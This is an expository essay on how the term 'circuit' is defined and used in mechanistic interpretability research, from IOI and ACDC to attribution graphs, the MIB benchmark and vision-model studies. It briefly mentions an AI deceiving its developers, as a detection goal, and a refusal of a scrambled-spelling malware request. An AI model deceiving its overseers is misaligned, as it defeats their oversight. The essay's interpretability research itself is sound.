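The set $K$ is needed because some heads are redundant, so removing one backup head may change nothing until the others are gone. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough to include some that changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

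Judging circuits by faithfulness alone can favour one that leaves out more of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues built a "naïve" circuit with about half as many heads as their full circuit, omitting the backup and negative name movers among others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. The naïve circuit did worse than the full one when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both did about equally badly in the deliberate search for bad cases.

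The explanation did make a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day before the one in which John hands something over. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent normally. An extra sentence that mentioned John instead did not increase errors, so the length of the text was not the cause. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

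### Automating the search

Finding such a circuit by hand takes a very long series of patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that several projects had followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, with a dataset and a metric for it, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to remove as many parts as they can. The paper automates this last step with an algorithm called ACDC.

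ACDC begins with the full graph and moves backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the signal on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, and checks how much the model's predictions change. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H'$ the same subgraph without the edge. ACDC deletes the edge permanently if

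$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher sets. For example, suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and earlier deletions have already brought the divergence to 0.10. An edge whose removal takes it to 0.12 goes, while one whose removal takes it to 0.40 stays. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test case was a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the earlier circuit. It also recovered all five of that circuit's component types.

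ACDC was less reliable on other tests, and Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that it is not robust. Two of these tests used tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. In one case the result also depended on the order in which it examined the edges.

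ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching, runs the model once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted one, then makes one backward pass. A backward pass is the calculation used in training to find gradients, which show how fast an output changes when an internal value changes slightly. The score of an edge is

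$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $e$ is the signal on the edge and $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. If the signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect of patching is −0.8. The algorithm calculates this for every edge at once, ranks the edges by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top $k$.

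The estimate assumes that the effect changes linearly with the signal, which is often wrong. On one task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. Even so, the method matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This result may reflect the standard as much as the method because, as Syed and colleagues noted, the human-found circuits are themselves imperfect, and there are none for behaviours that nobody has studied yet. A later version, EAP-IG, improves the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs.

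Automation also changed the end result of a circuit search. Wang and colleagues had described what each class of heads does and tested most of these descriptions. ACDC and edge attribution patching output a list of edges, perhaps including one from the MLP in layer 5 to a head in layer 9, with no indication of what passes along them. Conmy and colleagues wrote, "After successfully isolating a subgraph, one has found a circuit," and left the researcher to work out afterwards what each node does. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise describes attribution patching as a way to find a circuit in two forward passes and one backward pass. Under the 2020 definition, a researcher at this stage would have only candidates for a circuit, because nobody would yet know which features the nodes represent.

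### Circuits made of learned features

The output of these algorithms is hard to interpret if each node is a head or an MLP layer with many functions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore used features from sparse autoencoders as nodes in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained autoencoders on the attention, MLP and residual stream activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and used gradients to estimate which features mattered for a task.

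An autoencoder never reproduces the original activations exactly. Here the error was between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. Marks and colleagues added this error to the graph as extra nodes, so that the features and errors together account for everything the model computes, but the error nodes have no interpretation.

One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose "does" over "do", despite the nearby plural noun "managers". Averaged over four such tasks, fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while a circuit of ordinary neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. The comparison favours the features a little, because an error node can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream sharply reduced performance. The researchers measured faithfulness only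 from layer 2 onwards, since the earliest layers mostly handle specific words that may not appear in the test sentences.

For the athlete sentence, they studied a circuit of 86 nodes in detail. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause "that the managers like" and bring that information forward to that point. This is close to an algorithm that a person can follow, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it recovered about a fifth of the behaviour. They had set a high threshold for including nodes so that there would be a manageable number to label.

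The most persuasive result was a practical use of a circuit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent without retraining. The person had to understand the features well enough to judge their relevance, but didn't need a full account of how they interact.

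The same paper describes a pipeline that automatically picks out thousands of behaviours and finds a circuit for each, which is more than anyone could examine by hand.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's approach also does not use a dataset. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model chose one token after one prompt. The result, called an attribution graph, describes a substitute for the model.

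To build the substitute, they train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the outputs of all the model's MLPs using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with this network gives a "replacement model". For each prompt, they then fix the attention weights at their values in the original model and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors.

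After these adjustments, the value of every edge between features is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its weight to the later one. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge has a value of 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of all the edges coming into it. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by 20 per cent.

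For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features that promote the right letter in the right place. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of paths estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out its last digit, and they combine to give 95.

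The adjusted substitute is built to produce exactly the original output, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, though by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

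Ameisen and colleagues also reported how much the method misses:

- Without the corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of cases. (They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude the obvious ones.)
- The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
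- The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature.
- When they changed a feature in both the substitute and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

The method fails completely on some prompts. When Claude refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

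Fixing the attention weights is a more serious limitation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head predicts "Sally" because that name followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely. It doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", which Elhage and colleagues had explained for much smaller models in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this could count as a step backwards.

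Attribution graphs partly return to the 2020 meaning, since their nodes are features and their edges come from weights. But the weights belong partly to the substitute, and the value of each edge depends on the activations for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried reading the weights without reference to a prompt. This was generally difficult because many large weights connect features that are never active together. When they looked only at features used in two-digit addition, however, most of the connections made sense.

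Two Anthropic Fellows have since developed *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that makes the method widely available. According to its project description, the library gives users "a full circuit / attribution graph", as though the two terms meant the same thing.

### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers needed a common test for the many methods of finding circuits, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provided one. One of its two tracks compares these methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters). The tasks are the names task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

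They define the faithfulness of a circuit as a fraction:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that papers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some researchers want to find the parts that help the model get the right answer, while others want every part that affects the answer, including those that hurt its performance, like the negative name movers. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can outperform the model, which meets the first goal but not the second. The benchmark therefore has a score for each goal. The first is the area under $f$ as the circuit grows from a tiny fraction of the model's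 edges to all of them, where higher is better. The second is the area between $f$ and 1, where 0 is perfect.

The scores below are for the second measure and include those of one new method from a 2025 competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the competition's results.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
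|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs version) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Filtering out unstable edges (2025 entry) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The gradient methods perform far better than chance, and better than the method that never intervenes on the model. They perform worst on the science questions, the most realistic task. Mueller and colleagues found that the inputs version of EAP-IG performed best on average across both measures.

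The 2025 entry starts from EAP-IG scores and removes edges that help on some samples and hurt on others. According to Arad and colleagues, this made the circuits behave more like the full model, although it did badly on one combination of model and task in the table. Combining the scores of several methods also worked well, especially on the first measure, where the best circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small scored 2.43. This means that, on average, they preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did.

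The near-zero scores are less impressive than they look because the measure gives very little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people might be able to understand. Circuits with less than 2 per cent of the model's edges take up only 2 per cent of the area, so a method could score about 0.02 even if all of them failed completely. ACDC's circuit for the war sentence was in this range, with about 0.2 per cent of the edges.

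The benchmark also includes a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit for the names task, so they can score how well a method ranks the right edges above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.81, for a version of EAP-IG that averages over internal activations, while the version that averages over inputs scored 0.71. Full activation patching of every edge scored only 0.28, though it had scored an almost perfect 0.02 (lower is better) for matching GPT-2 small's behaviour on the same task. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is slow. It also tests each edge alone, which can mislead when other edges can compensate for the one being tested.

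### The case for defining circuits by behaviour

The best argument for this meaning is that it rests on interventions. A large weight or a successful probe can identify something the model never uses. If the model still chooses "Mary" over "John" after researchers replace the output of every head outside the circuit, the heads in the circuit must carry the information that distinguishes the two names, possibly with help from the MLPs.

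The results are also measurable. Two teams that propose different subgraphs can run both on the same held-out sentences and see which performs better, whereas two teams that read the weights of the same model have no obvious way to settle whose account is better. Wang and colleagues found the weaknesses of their own circuit by running such tests.

The methods also work on models that nobody designed to be easy to interpret. Edge attribution patching runs on an existing model with 8 billion parameters, and attribution graphs have been useful on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Weight-sparse training, by contrast, requires a new model that takes far more compute. Even an unexplained subgraph can help, since it is much easier to work out what 68 edges do than what 32,000 do.

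Finding a subgraph locates a behaviour without explaining it, so explanation is the next step. Researchers who begin with the weights also have to decide where to look. A more serious problem is that the result depends on the test. Mueller and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it swaps one name for a random one, the circuit is for choosing between the right name and a random name, which is not quite the same as producing the right name. Different subgraphs can also sometimes preserve the same behaviour. So a good score supports a claim about a particular dataset, corruption and metric, but the claim that the model uses one specific algorithm needs further evidence.

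### What each version kept and dropped

| Version | Weights | Roles of the parts | How far the claim extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features and weights (2020) | Read directly | Required for every node | Any input, in principle |
| Wang and colleagues | Used to check some heads | Given for each class of heads, but not for MLPs | One kind of sentence |
| ACDC and edge attribution patching | Not interpreted | None until someone adds them | One dataset and its corrupted prompts |
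| Marks and colleagues | Edges are estimated effects | Labels for features, none for errors | One dataset |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Partly those of a substitute model, with attention fixed | Labels for features, none for errors | One prompt |

Papers often trace all of these to the same source. For instance, Mueller and colleagues cite *Zoom In* for the term "circuit", but the nodes in their benchmark are typically attention heads and MLP layers, and nobody has to say what any of them represents.

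The survey by Barez and colleagues defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges represent the flow of information between them. Together, the parts contribute to some computation or behaviour. This definition is broad enough to cover every row of the table, and it doesn't require anyone to have read the weights or explained the nodes.

The survey separates two lines of research. "Capability circuit discovery" looks for a small set of components that can reproduce an ability across a dataset, as Wang and colleagues did. "Query-level circuit discovery" traces how features led to the answer for a single input, as attribution graphs do. A paper of either kind might report "the circuit for addition", but researchers should have tested a capability circuit on many sums, while they may have traced a query-level circuit only for 36 plus 59.

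## The broad meaning in applied papers, and how it spread

Each version of "circuit" in the table above picks out part of a network, or of a substitute for one. Some applied papers use the word more broadly, for any account of where information sits or flows in a model. The video paper by Zhang and colleagues is a good example to examine because it has controls, causal experiments and a practical result. We can therefore ask whether "circuit" is the right name for its findings without dismissing the findings.

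### Two circuits in a video-language model

A video-language model joins a vision model to a language model. The vision model turns video frames into vectors, and a projection layer converts these into video tokens, which have the same format as the language model's word embeddings. The language model then processes the video tokens and the question as one sequence.

Zhang and colleagues studied where such a model stores information about objects and events. For their "Circuit 1", they tested whether the information about an object is in the video tokens that cover it. They replaced the embeddings of those tokens with an average embedding and asked the model two kinds of question. For open questions, such as "Which object did the person throw in the video?", they began the model's answer with "The object is" so that the next token should name the object. For closed questions, they asked whether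 a certain object was in the video and looked for answers that flipped from "Yes" to "No".

As controls, they replaced random tokens and "register" tokens, in which vision models may store information about the whole image. Accuracy depended more on which tokens they replaced than on how many. On open questions, the video-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT kept 17.3 per cent of its original accuracy after they replaced about 354 object tokens, but 89.3 per cent after they replaced 900 random ones.

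Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with 34 billion parameters to see whether the result held in larger models, and the contrast was less clear. On open questions, replacing 304 object tokens left the image-trained version with 9.3 per cent of its accuracy, but replacing just 100 random tokens reduced it to 54.3 per cent. Oddly, replacing 900 random tokens did no more damage than replacing 100. On closed questions, the video-trained version kept 29.7 per cent of its accuracy without 100 random tokens and 1.8 per cent without 13 register tokens, which is worse than any of the object ablations. Anything that makes a model more likely to say "No" will look like a lost object on this test, so the closed questions are weak evidence for that model. The open questions still favour the researchers' conclusion.

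The core of "Circuit 2" is the logit lens. Zhang and colleagues applied it at the positions of the object tokens and recorded how much probability went to the right word after each layer. If the word consists of several tokens, they added up the probabilities of the pieces:

$$P(s_c \mid h_i^{(\ell)}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{T}(s_c)} P(w \mid h_i^{(\ell)})$$

Here $s_c$ is the concept, such as "microwave", $\mathcal{T}(s_c)$ is the set of its tokens, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. If the tokens were "micro" and "wave", a vector for ocean waves would also score well, so the measure can slightly overstate how well a vector represents the concept. In the 34-billion-parameter models, the probability stayed near zero until about layer 40 and then rose sharply. The researchers concluded that concepts take a form close to language only in the later layers. Some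 of this pattern could come from the lens, which often works badly on early layers.

Zhang and colleagues then used these results to improve the models. They scored attention heads by how they attend to the video, picked those that seemed to specialise in time, and amplified them within the range of layers suggested by Circuit 2. This raised scores on TempCompass, a benchmark that relies heavily on understanding time in videos, by up to 2.4 percentage points. They say that the gain validates their analysis. It gives some support to their choice of layers and heads, but amplifying a head can help a model for many reasons, and the gain provides little evidence about the object tokens in Circuit 1.

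### What the two circuits consist of

Circuit 1 gives a set of places in the input that hold information about the object, and Circuit 2 gives a range of layers in which the right words become readable. Neither is a subgraph that could be run with the rest of the model ablated, because neither specifies which heads, MLPs or edges to keep. The heads that the researchers amplified in a later step are components, but the researchers chose them for their usefulness and didn't test whether they are enough to produce the behaviour.

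"Circuit" seems to mean a stage of the investigation here. In the summary of an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that Circuit 1 "establishes" where object information is and that Circuit 2 "shows" when it becomes meaningful, and these verbs fit an experiment better than a part of a network.

They also knew the narrower usage. The same version describes circuit analysis as an approach that assumes only some of a model's parameters are crucial, so researchers can simplify the model into a sparse circuit. It lists projection into the vocabulary, the family of methods that includes the logit lens, as a separate approach, so Circuit 2 was not circuit analysis by their own classification.

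That version also had a "Circuit 3", which dealt with attention. The researchers stopped the last position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to certain video tokens, either in one of five groups of layers or in all layers at once. The video-trained model still answered 68 per cent of questions correctly when they blocked the object tokens in every layer, but only 3 per cent when they blocked everything except the object. The comparison is uneven because the rest of a video usually takes up far more tokens than one object.

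The 68 per cent is more informative when compared with Circuit 1. Erasing the object tokens nearly destroyed the model's ability to name the object, but preventing the last position from reading them directly did much less harm. Presumably other positions collect the information first and pass it on. A circuit in the behaviour-preserving sense would specify which heads do this. Circuit 3 came closest of the three because it intervened on connections inside the model, but it blocked all the heads in a layer together, so it couldn't separate their effects. The revised version puts the experiment in the appendix as "auxiliary evidence" and no longer gives it a circuit number.

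### The same experiments without the word

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) ran similar experiments in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, but never called any of this a circuit in the main text. They studied how models that answer questions about images locate objects. They replaced object tokens with an average embedding and compared the effect with that of replacing random and register tokens.

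Their controls were stricter in that they excluded objects a model could guess from the rest of the photograph, such as a microwave in a kitchen. The researchers made a copy of each photograph with the object painted out, and kept only the cases in which every model recognised the object in the original and failed to recognise it in the copy. This left 2,248 of the initial 6,403 objects.

In the smallest model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, removing the object's tokens (about 8 per cent of the image) reduced the score for drawing a box around the object from 35.3 to 5.9 per cent. Removing the same number of random tokens left it at 35.1. Schaumlöffel and colleagues then filled the area around an object with copies of its own tokens, in random order, and found that the predicted box grew to match. They concluded that the model treats the tokens as a container, where the object's extent matters but the arrangement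 of its parts hardly does. Shuffling the tokens within the object had almost no effect on the two LLaVA models, which fits this account. The paper describes the overall drop as slight, but the third model, InternVL-3.5, fell from 72.6 to 37.7 per cent.

They also examined the model in more detail than Zhang and colleagues did. For 50 images, they ran the model on the copy without the object and patched in the output of one attention head at a time from the run on the original. They measured how much of the difference in perplexity (which is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability) each head recovered, as with the fraction recovered for the logit difference. Most heads scored near zero, and the few that mattered were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Switching off the highest-scoring heads damaged localisation far more than switching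 off the same number of low-scoring ones.

The result is a ranked list of heads backed by causal evidence, which is closer to a behaviour-preserving circuit than anything in Zhang and colleagues' two analyses. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call their findings "mechanisms" and "pathways". They didn't trace the edges between the heads or test whether the important heads could do the task with the others ablated.

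### Circuits of edges in image classifiers

Other researchers do extract circuits from vision models in the behaviour-preserving sense. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted ACDC to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They define a circuit as a subset of the edges between attention heads and MLPs. It is faithful if it performs no worse on the task than the full model, within a small tolerance. (Wang and colleagues took the absolute value of the gap. Here a circuit that outperforms the full model also counts as faithful.)

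To find the circuit for "zebra", for example, they take photographs of zebras and make corrupted copies in which software has removed the animal and filled in the background. They then test the edges one by one, as in ACDC, and discard an edge if the model's score for "zebra" barely changes when that edge's signal is replaced with the one from the corrupted copy. They treat all the heads in a layer as sharing a single input, which leaves far fewer edges to test but means that the circuit can't show which head in a layer receives a signal.

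The circuits needed up to ten times fewer edges than those from earlier methods. The researchers chose the edges by logit difference and judged the finished circuit by accuracy, which they had not directly optimised. However, the test images for a class circuit all show the target class, so a subgraph that output "zebra" for every image could also pass. Żukowska and colleagues separately examined how specific the circuits are to their classes.

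The researchers also used a circuit to make the model more resistant to typographic attacks, in which someone adds text to an image to make the model misclassify it, for example by writing "dog" on a picture of a cat. They found the circuit that responds to the text, worked out how its activations differ with and without the attack, and subtracted that difference at the circuit's edges.

Żukowska and colleagues mention several earlier projects on circuits in vision models. One kind prunes a network down to the part that preserves a chosen feature, which is close to the behaviour-preserving sense of "circuit". Another groups neurons by "functional connectivity", or how their activations depend on one another across layers. A third looks for influential paths, which are sequences of neurons that jointly drive a prediction. The evidence varies, but each kind at least identifies neurons that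 another researcher could ablate.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* uses "circuit" more loosely. Its section on circuit discovery includes a study that patched activations in BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and suggested that visual information is located in the final layers. This is causal evidence about components, but the survey identifies only a region of the model and gives no subgraph.

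| Work | What the researchers changed or measured | What they found | Subgraph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Circuit 1 | Embeddings of chosen video tokens | Where object information sits in the input | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, Circuit 2 | Mainly logit-lens readings | Layers where the right words appear | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, earlier Circuit 3 | Attention to chosen tokens, all heads together | Layers that draw on the object or its surroundings | No |
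| Schaumlöffel and colleagues (no "circuit") | Tokens, attention and single heads | Ranked heads for each task | No, since there are no edges |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Single edges | Edges that preserve recognition of a class | Yes |

### Is the broad meaning defensible?

Zhang and colleagues could defend their use of the word "circuit". Circuit 1 is a causal experiment. It shows that changing the object tokens changes the answer, which an attention map or a probe can't establish. The results are also useful for improving the model and for deciding where to look next. Searching for edges in a model with 34 billion parameters, over hundreds of video tokens, is hard, and knowing that the interesting changes begin around layer 40 narrows the search.

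They could add that the meanings of words change. Physicists kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "indivisible", after they learned to split atoms. The use of "circuit" had already shifted from features to attention heads, and Olah himself used it that way in 2023. The definition by Barez and colleagues allows edges that represent the flow of information. Under that definition, object tokens feeding into later layers and then into a few specialised heads could count as a very coarse circuit.

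The first two points justify the experiments, but not the name "circuit". Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran much the same ablations and learned at least as much from them without using the name. The point about changing words is stronger, but after every earlier change a circuit was still a part of a network or its substitute, so one could ask what was in it and what happened without it. For Circuit 1, the only answer to the first question is a set of video patches. The coarse version of the circuit avoids this problem, but it is a hypothesis until someone ablates everything outside the proposed route and checks that the behaviour survives.

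### How "mechanistic" acquired four meanings

Much better documentation exists for the history of a neighbouring word. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of its intermediate representations.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations.
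- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the mechanistic interpretability community.
- **Broad cultural:** any research on interpreting AI models, especially language models.

The logit-lens part of Circuit 2 qualifies under the broad sense but not the narrow technical one, because it only observes the model. Circuit 1 is harder to classify. It is causal, but the video tokens are intermediate representations only if we count the vision model as part of the system. If we consider only the language model, they are its input.

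The cultural senses came from a split between two groups of researchers. People in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the internals of language models since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on the subject in 2018, and by 2020 their main conference, ACL, had a track for it. They used probes, attention maps and studies of single neurons, often with causal checks.

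Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in computer vision. At the time, researchers usually explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. Many of Olah's colleagues distrusted these maps, and Olah wanted a name that would set circuit analysis apart from them. The approach was new in vision, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. When Olah's group and others turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers were already pursuing similar goals.

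The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, and many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, where NLP researchers tended not to see their work. When the two groups met, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. By then it was hard to separate the groups by method. For instance, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited for the technique.

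NLP researchers then began to adopt the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe joke that they did so because students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and there is free pizza, a reference to student societies that discuss AI risk over meals. They add that charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that when one professor asked aspiring PhD students what excited them most, the overwhelming answer was mechanistic interpretability. Venues also mattered, because the newcomers preferred general machine learning conferences and founded new workshops, while NLP venues struggled to attract them.

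This account is plausible, and Olah agreed in 2024 that the term had become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things". But much of the evidence is anecdotal. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite many social media posts but don't measure how many researchers changed their label or ask them why. They show that the incentives existed and that the label spread, but not that the incentives caused the spread.

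### The growth of the label

The label has become more common. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, when the topic appeared at three of the five conferences. The count rose 3.7-fold in the final year, but the conferences also grew, from 14,399 papers to 19,800, so the topic's share rose more slowly, from about 0.2 to 0.5 per cent.

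These figures come from software that extracts keywords from titles and authors' keyword lists, so they measure how often a label is used. Some of the growth could come from people relabeling work they would have done anyway. The method also misses papers that fit the topic but don't use the term. *Unboxing the Black Box* had the same problem with its own searches, which found only 23 publications for 2024 in one large academic database, up from 3 in 2022. It also noted that the database doesn't include blogs and forums.

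The field has also grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to the podcast host Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda. Most of these researchers must therefore have learned the field's vocabulary recently, possibly from papers that already used it loosely.

Some established readers accept the broader meaning. A 2026 forum post, *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, warns newcomers that "mech interp" in older texts means reverse-engineering a network's mechanisms, whereas it now covers any technique that looks at weights or activations to understand, explain or predict behaviour. The writer considers this change reasonable. The post illustrates the new meaning with a quotation from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposes a similar definition but says the field has no consensus. *A Pragmatic Vision* also expresses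 disappointment with progress on the older, more demanding project, so its broader definition accompanies a deliberate change in research priorities.

One commenter objected that it would be "perverse" to apply "mechanistic interpretability" to probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and proposed keeping the term for work like the curve detectors and calling the rest "interpretability". The commenter accepted that clear terms matter more than terms that make sense from first principles, but still found the usage annoying. A reply linked to the posters from a 2026 workshop on mechanistic interpretability as evidence that people do use the term this way.

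The post also gives a practical reason to keep track of such changes. Someone who reads in an old text that mech interp could detect an AI that is deceiving its developers will misunderstand the claim if they take "mech interp" to mean any method that looks inside a model. The claim was about reverse-engineering the model's computation. The older project now has its own name, "ambitious mech interp", but the 2020 sense of "circuit" has no equally familiar replacement, so readers usually have to work out which sense a paper uses from its methods.

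### Did "circuit" spread for the same reasons?

None of these sources traces how "circuit" came to have its broad meaning, but they do include some looser definitions. Saphra and Wiegreffe define circuits as groups of components that closely replicate the full model's performance on a narrow task. They cite both *Zoom In* and Wang and colleagues for this definition, although only Wang and colleagues defined circuits that way. *Unboxing the Black Box* first describes circuits as features linked by weights, and in the next sentence as the smallest subgraphs responsible for a task. A reader who learned the word from either source would not know that it has had two meanings.

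The organisers of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability defined the field partly by the search for circuits, and *Unboxing the Black Box* calls circuit discovery the field's defining task. If finding circuits makes research mechanistic, and the mechanistic label attracts students and funding, researchers have a reason to describe their results as circuits. This is an inference, and it doesn't show why any particular team chose the word. Zhang and colleagues may have found "circuit" a natural word for a path that information takes through a model.

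Saphra and Wiegreffe's distinction between technical disagreements and group membership could help separate these explanations. Interpretability researchers disagreed about the technical content of "feature" and "illusion", and they usually settle such disputes by arguing in shared venues. "Mechanistic", however, also marked membership of a group. If "circuit" is mainly a technical term, its broad use should become rarer once authors and reviewers start asking for definitions. If it serves more to mark membership, definitions alone may not change much. To find out, someone would have to classify the evidence in a sample of papers that claim circuits, year by year, and compare authors from the two communities. The conference figures can't be used to test this because they count papers about mechanistic interpretability without recording what those papers mean by "circuit".

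Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important parts of an input, such as saliency maps. Under the broad usage, Circuit 1 counts as a circuit even though it too identifies the important parts of an input. It does so through interventions, which is an improvement on many saliency maps, but the question it answers is still much closer to theirs than to the one Olah asked about curve detectors.

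## Whether attention maps and token ablation can support a circuit claim

Attention maps and token ablation aren't enough to find a circuit, although people who use the term broadly may think they are, even if they agree that a circuit is a part of the model. For example, a head may attend to "Colosseum", and the model may stop answering "Rome" when the word is removed. The attention map doesn't show what the head does with the word, and token ablation doesn't show which heads use it.

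### A high weight can have a small effect

Imagine a head at the last position of "The Colosseum is in" with an attention weight of 0.9 on "The" and 0.1 on "Colosseum". Suppose that, at full weight, the value from "The" would raise the score of "Rome" by 0.1 and the value from "Colosseum" would raise it by 5. The attention weights scale these effects down to

$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$$

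so the word with a ninth of the attention has more than five times the effect.

How much a word matters also depends on how we remove it. If we zero out a word's contribution and leave the other word's attention weight unchanged, removing "The" lowers the head's contribution by 0.09 and removing "Colosseum" lowers it by 0.5. But if we block attention to "The" and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, "Colosseum" gets the full weight, and the head's contribution rises from 0.59 to 5. "The" contributes little, but it takes up attention that would otherwise go to "Colosseum".

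Another problem is that the value comes from the residual stream at that position, which by the middle layers also contains information from other words. A head that attends to "is" may be copying something that an earlier head moved there from "Colosseum". A later component can also cancel even a large contribution.

Wang and colleagues avoided these problems in the names task by treating the name movers' high attention to "Mary" only as a clue that they still had to test.

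### The 2019 dispute

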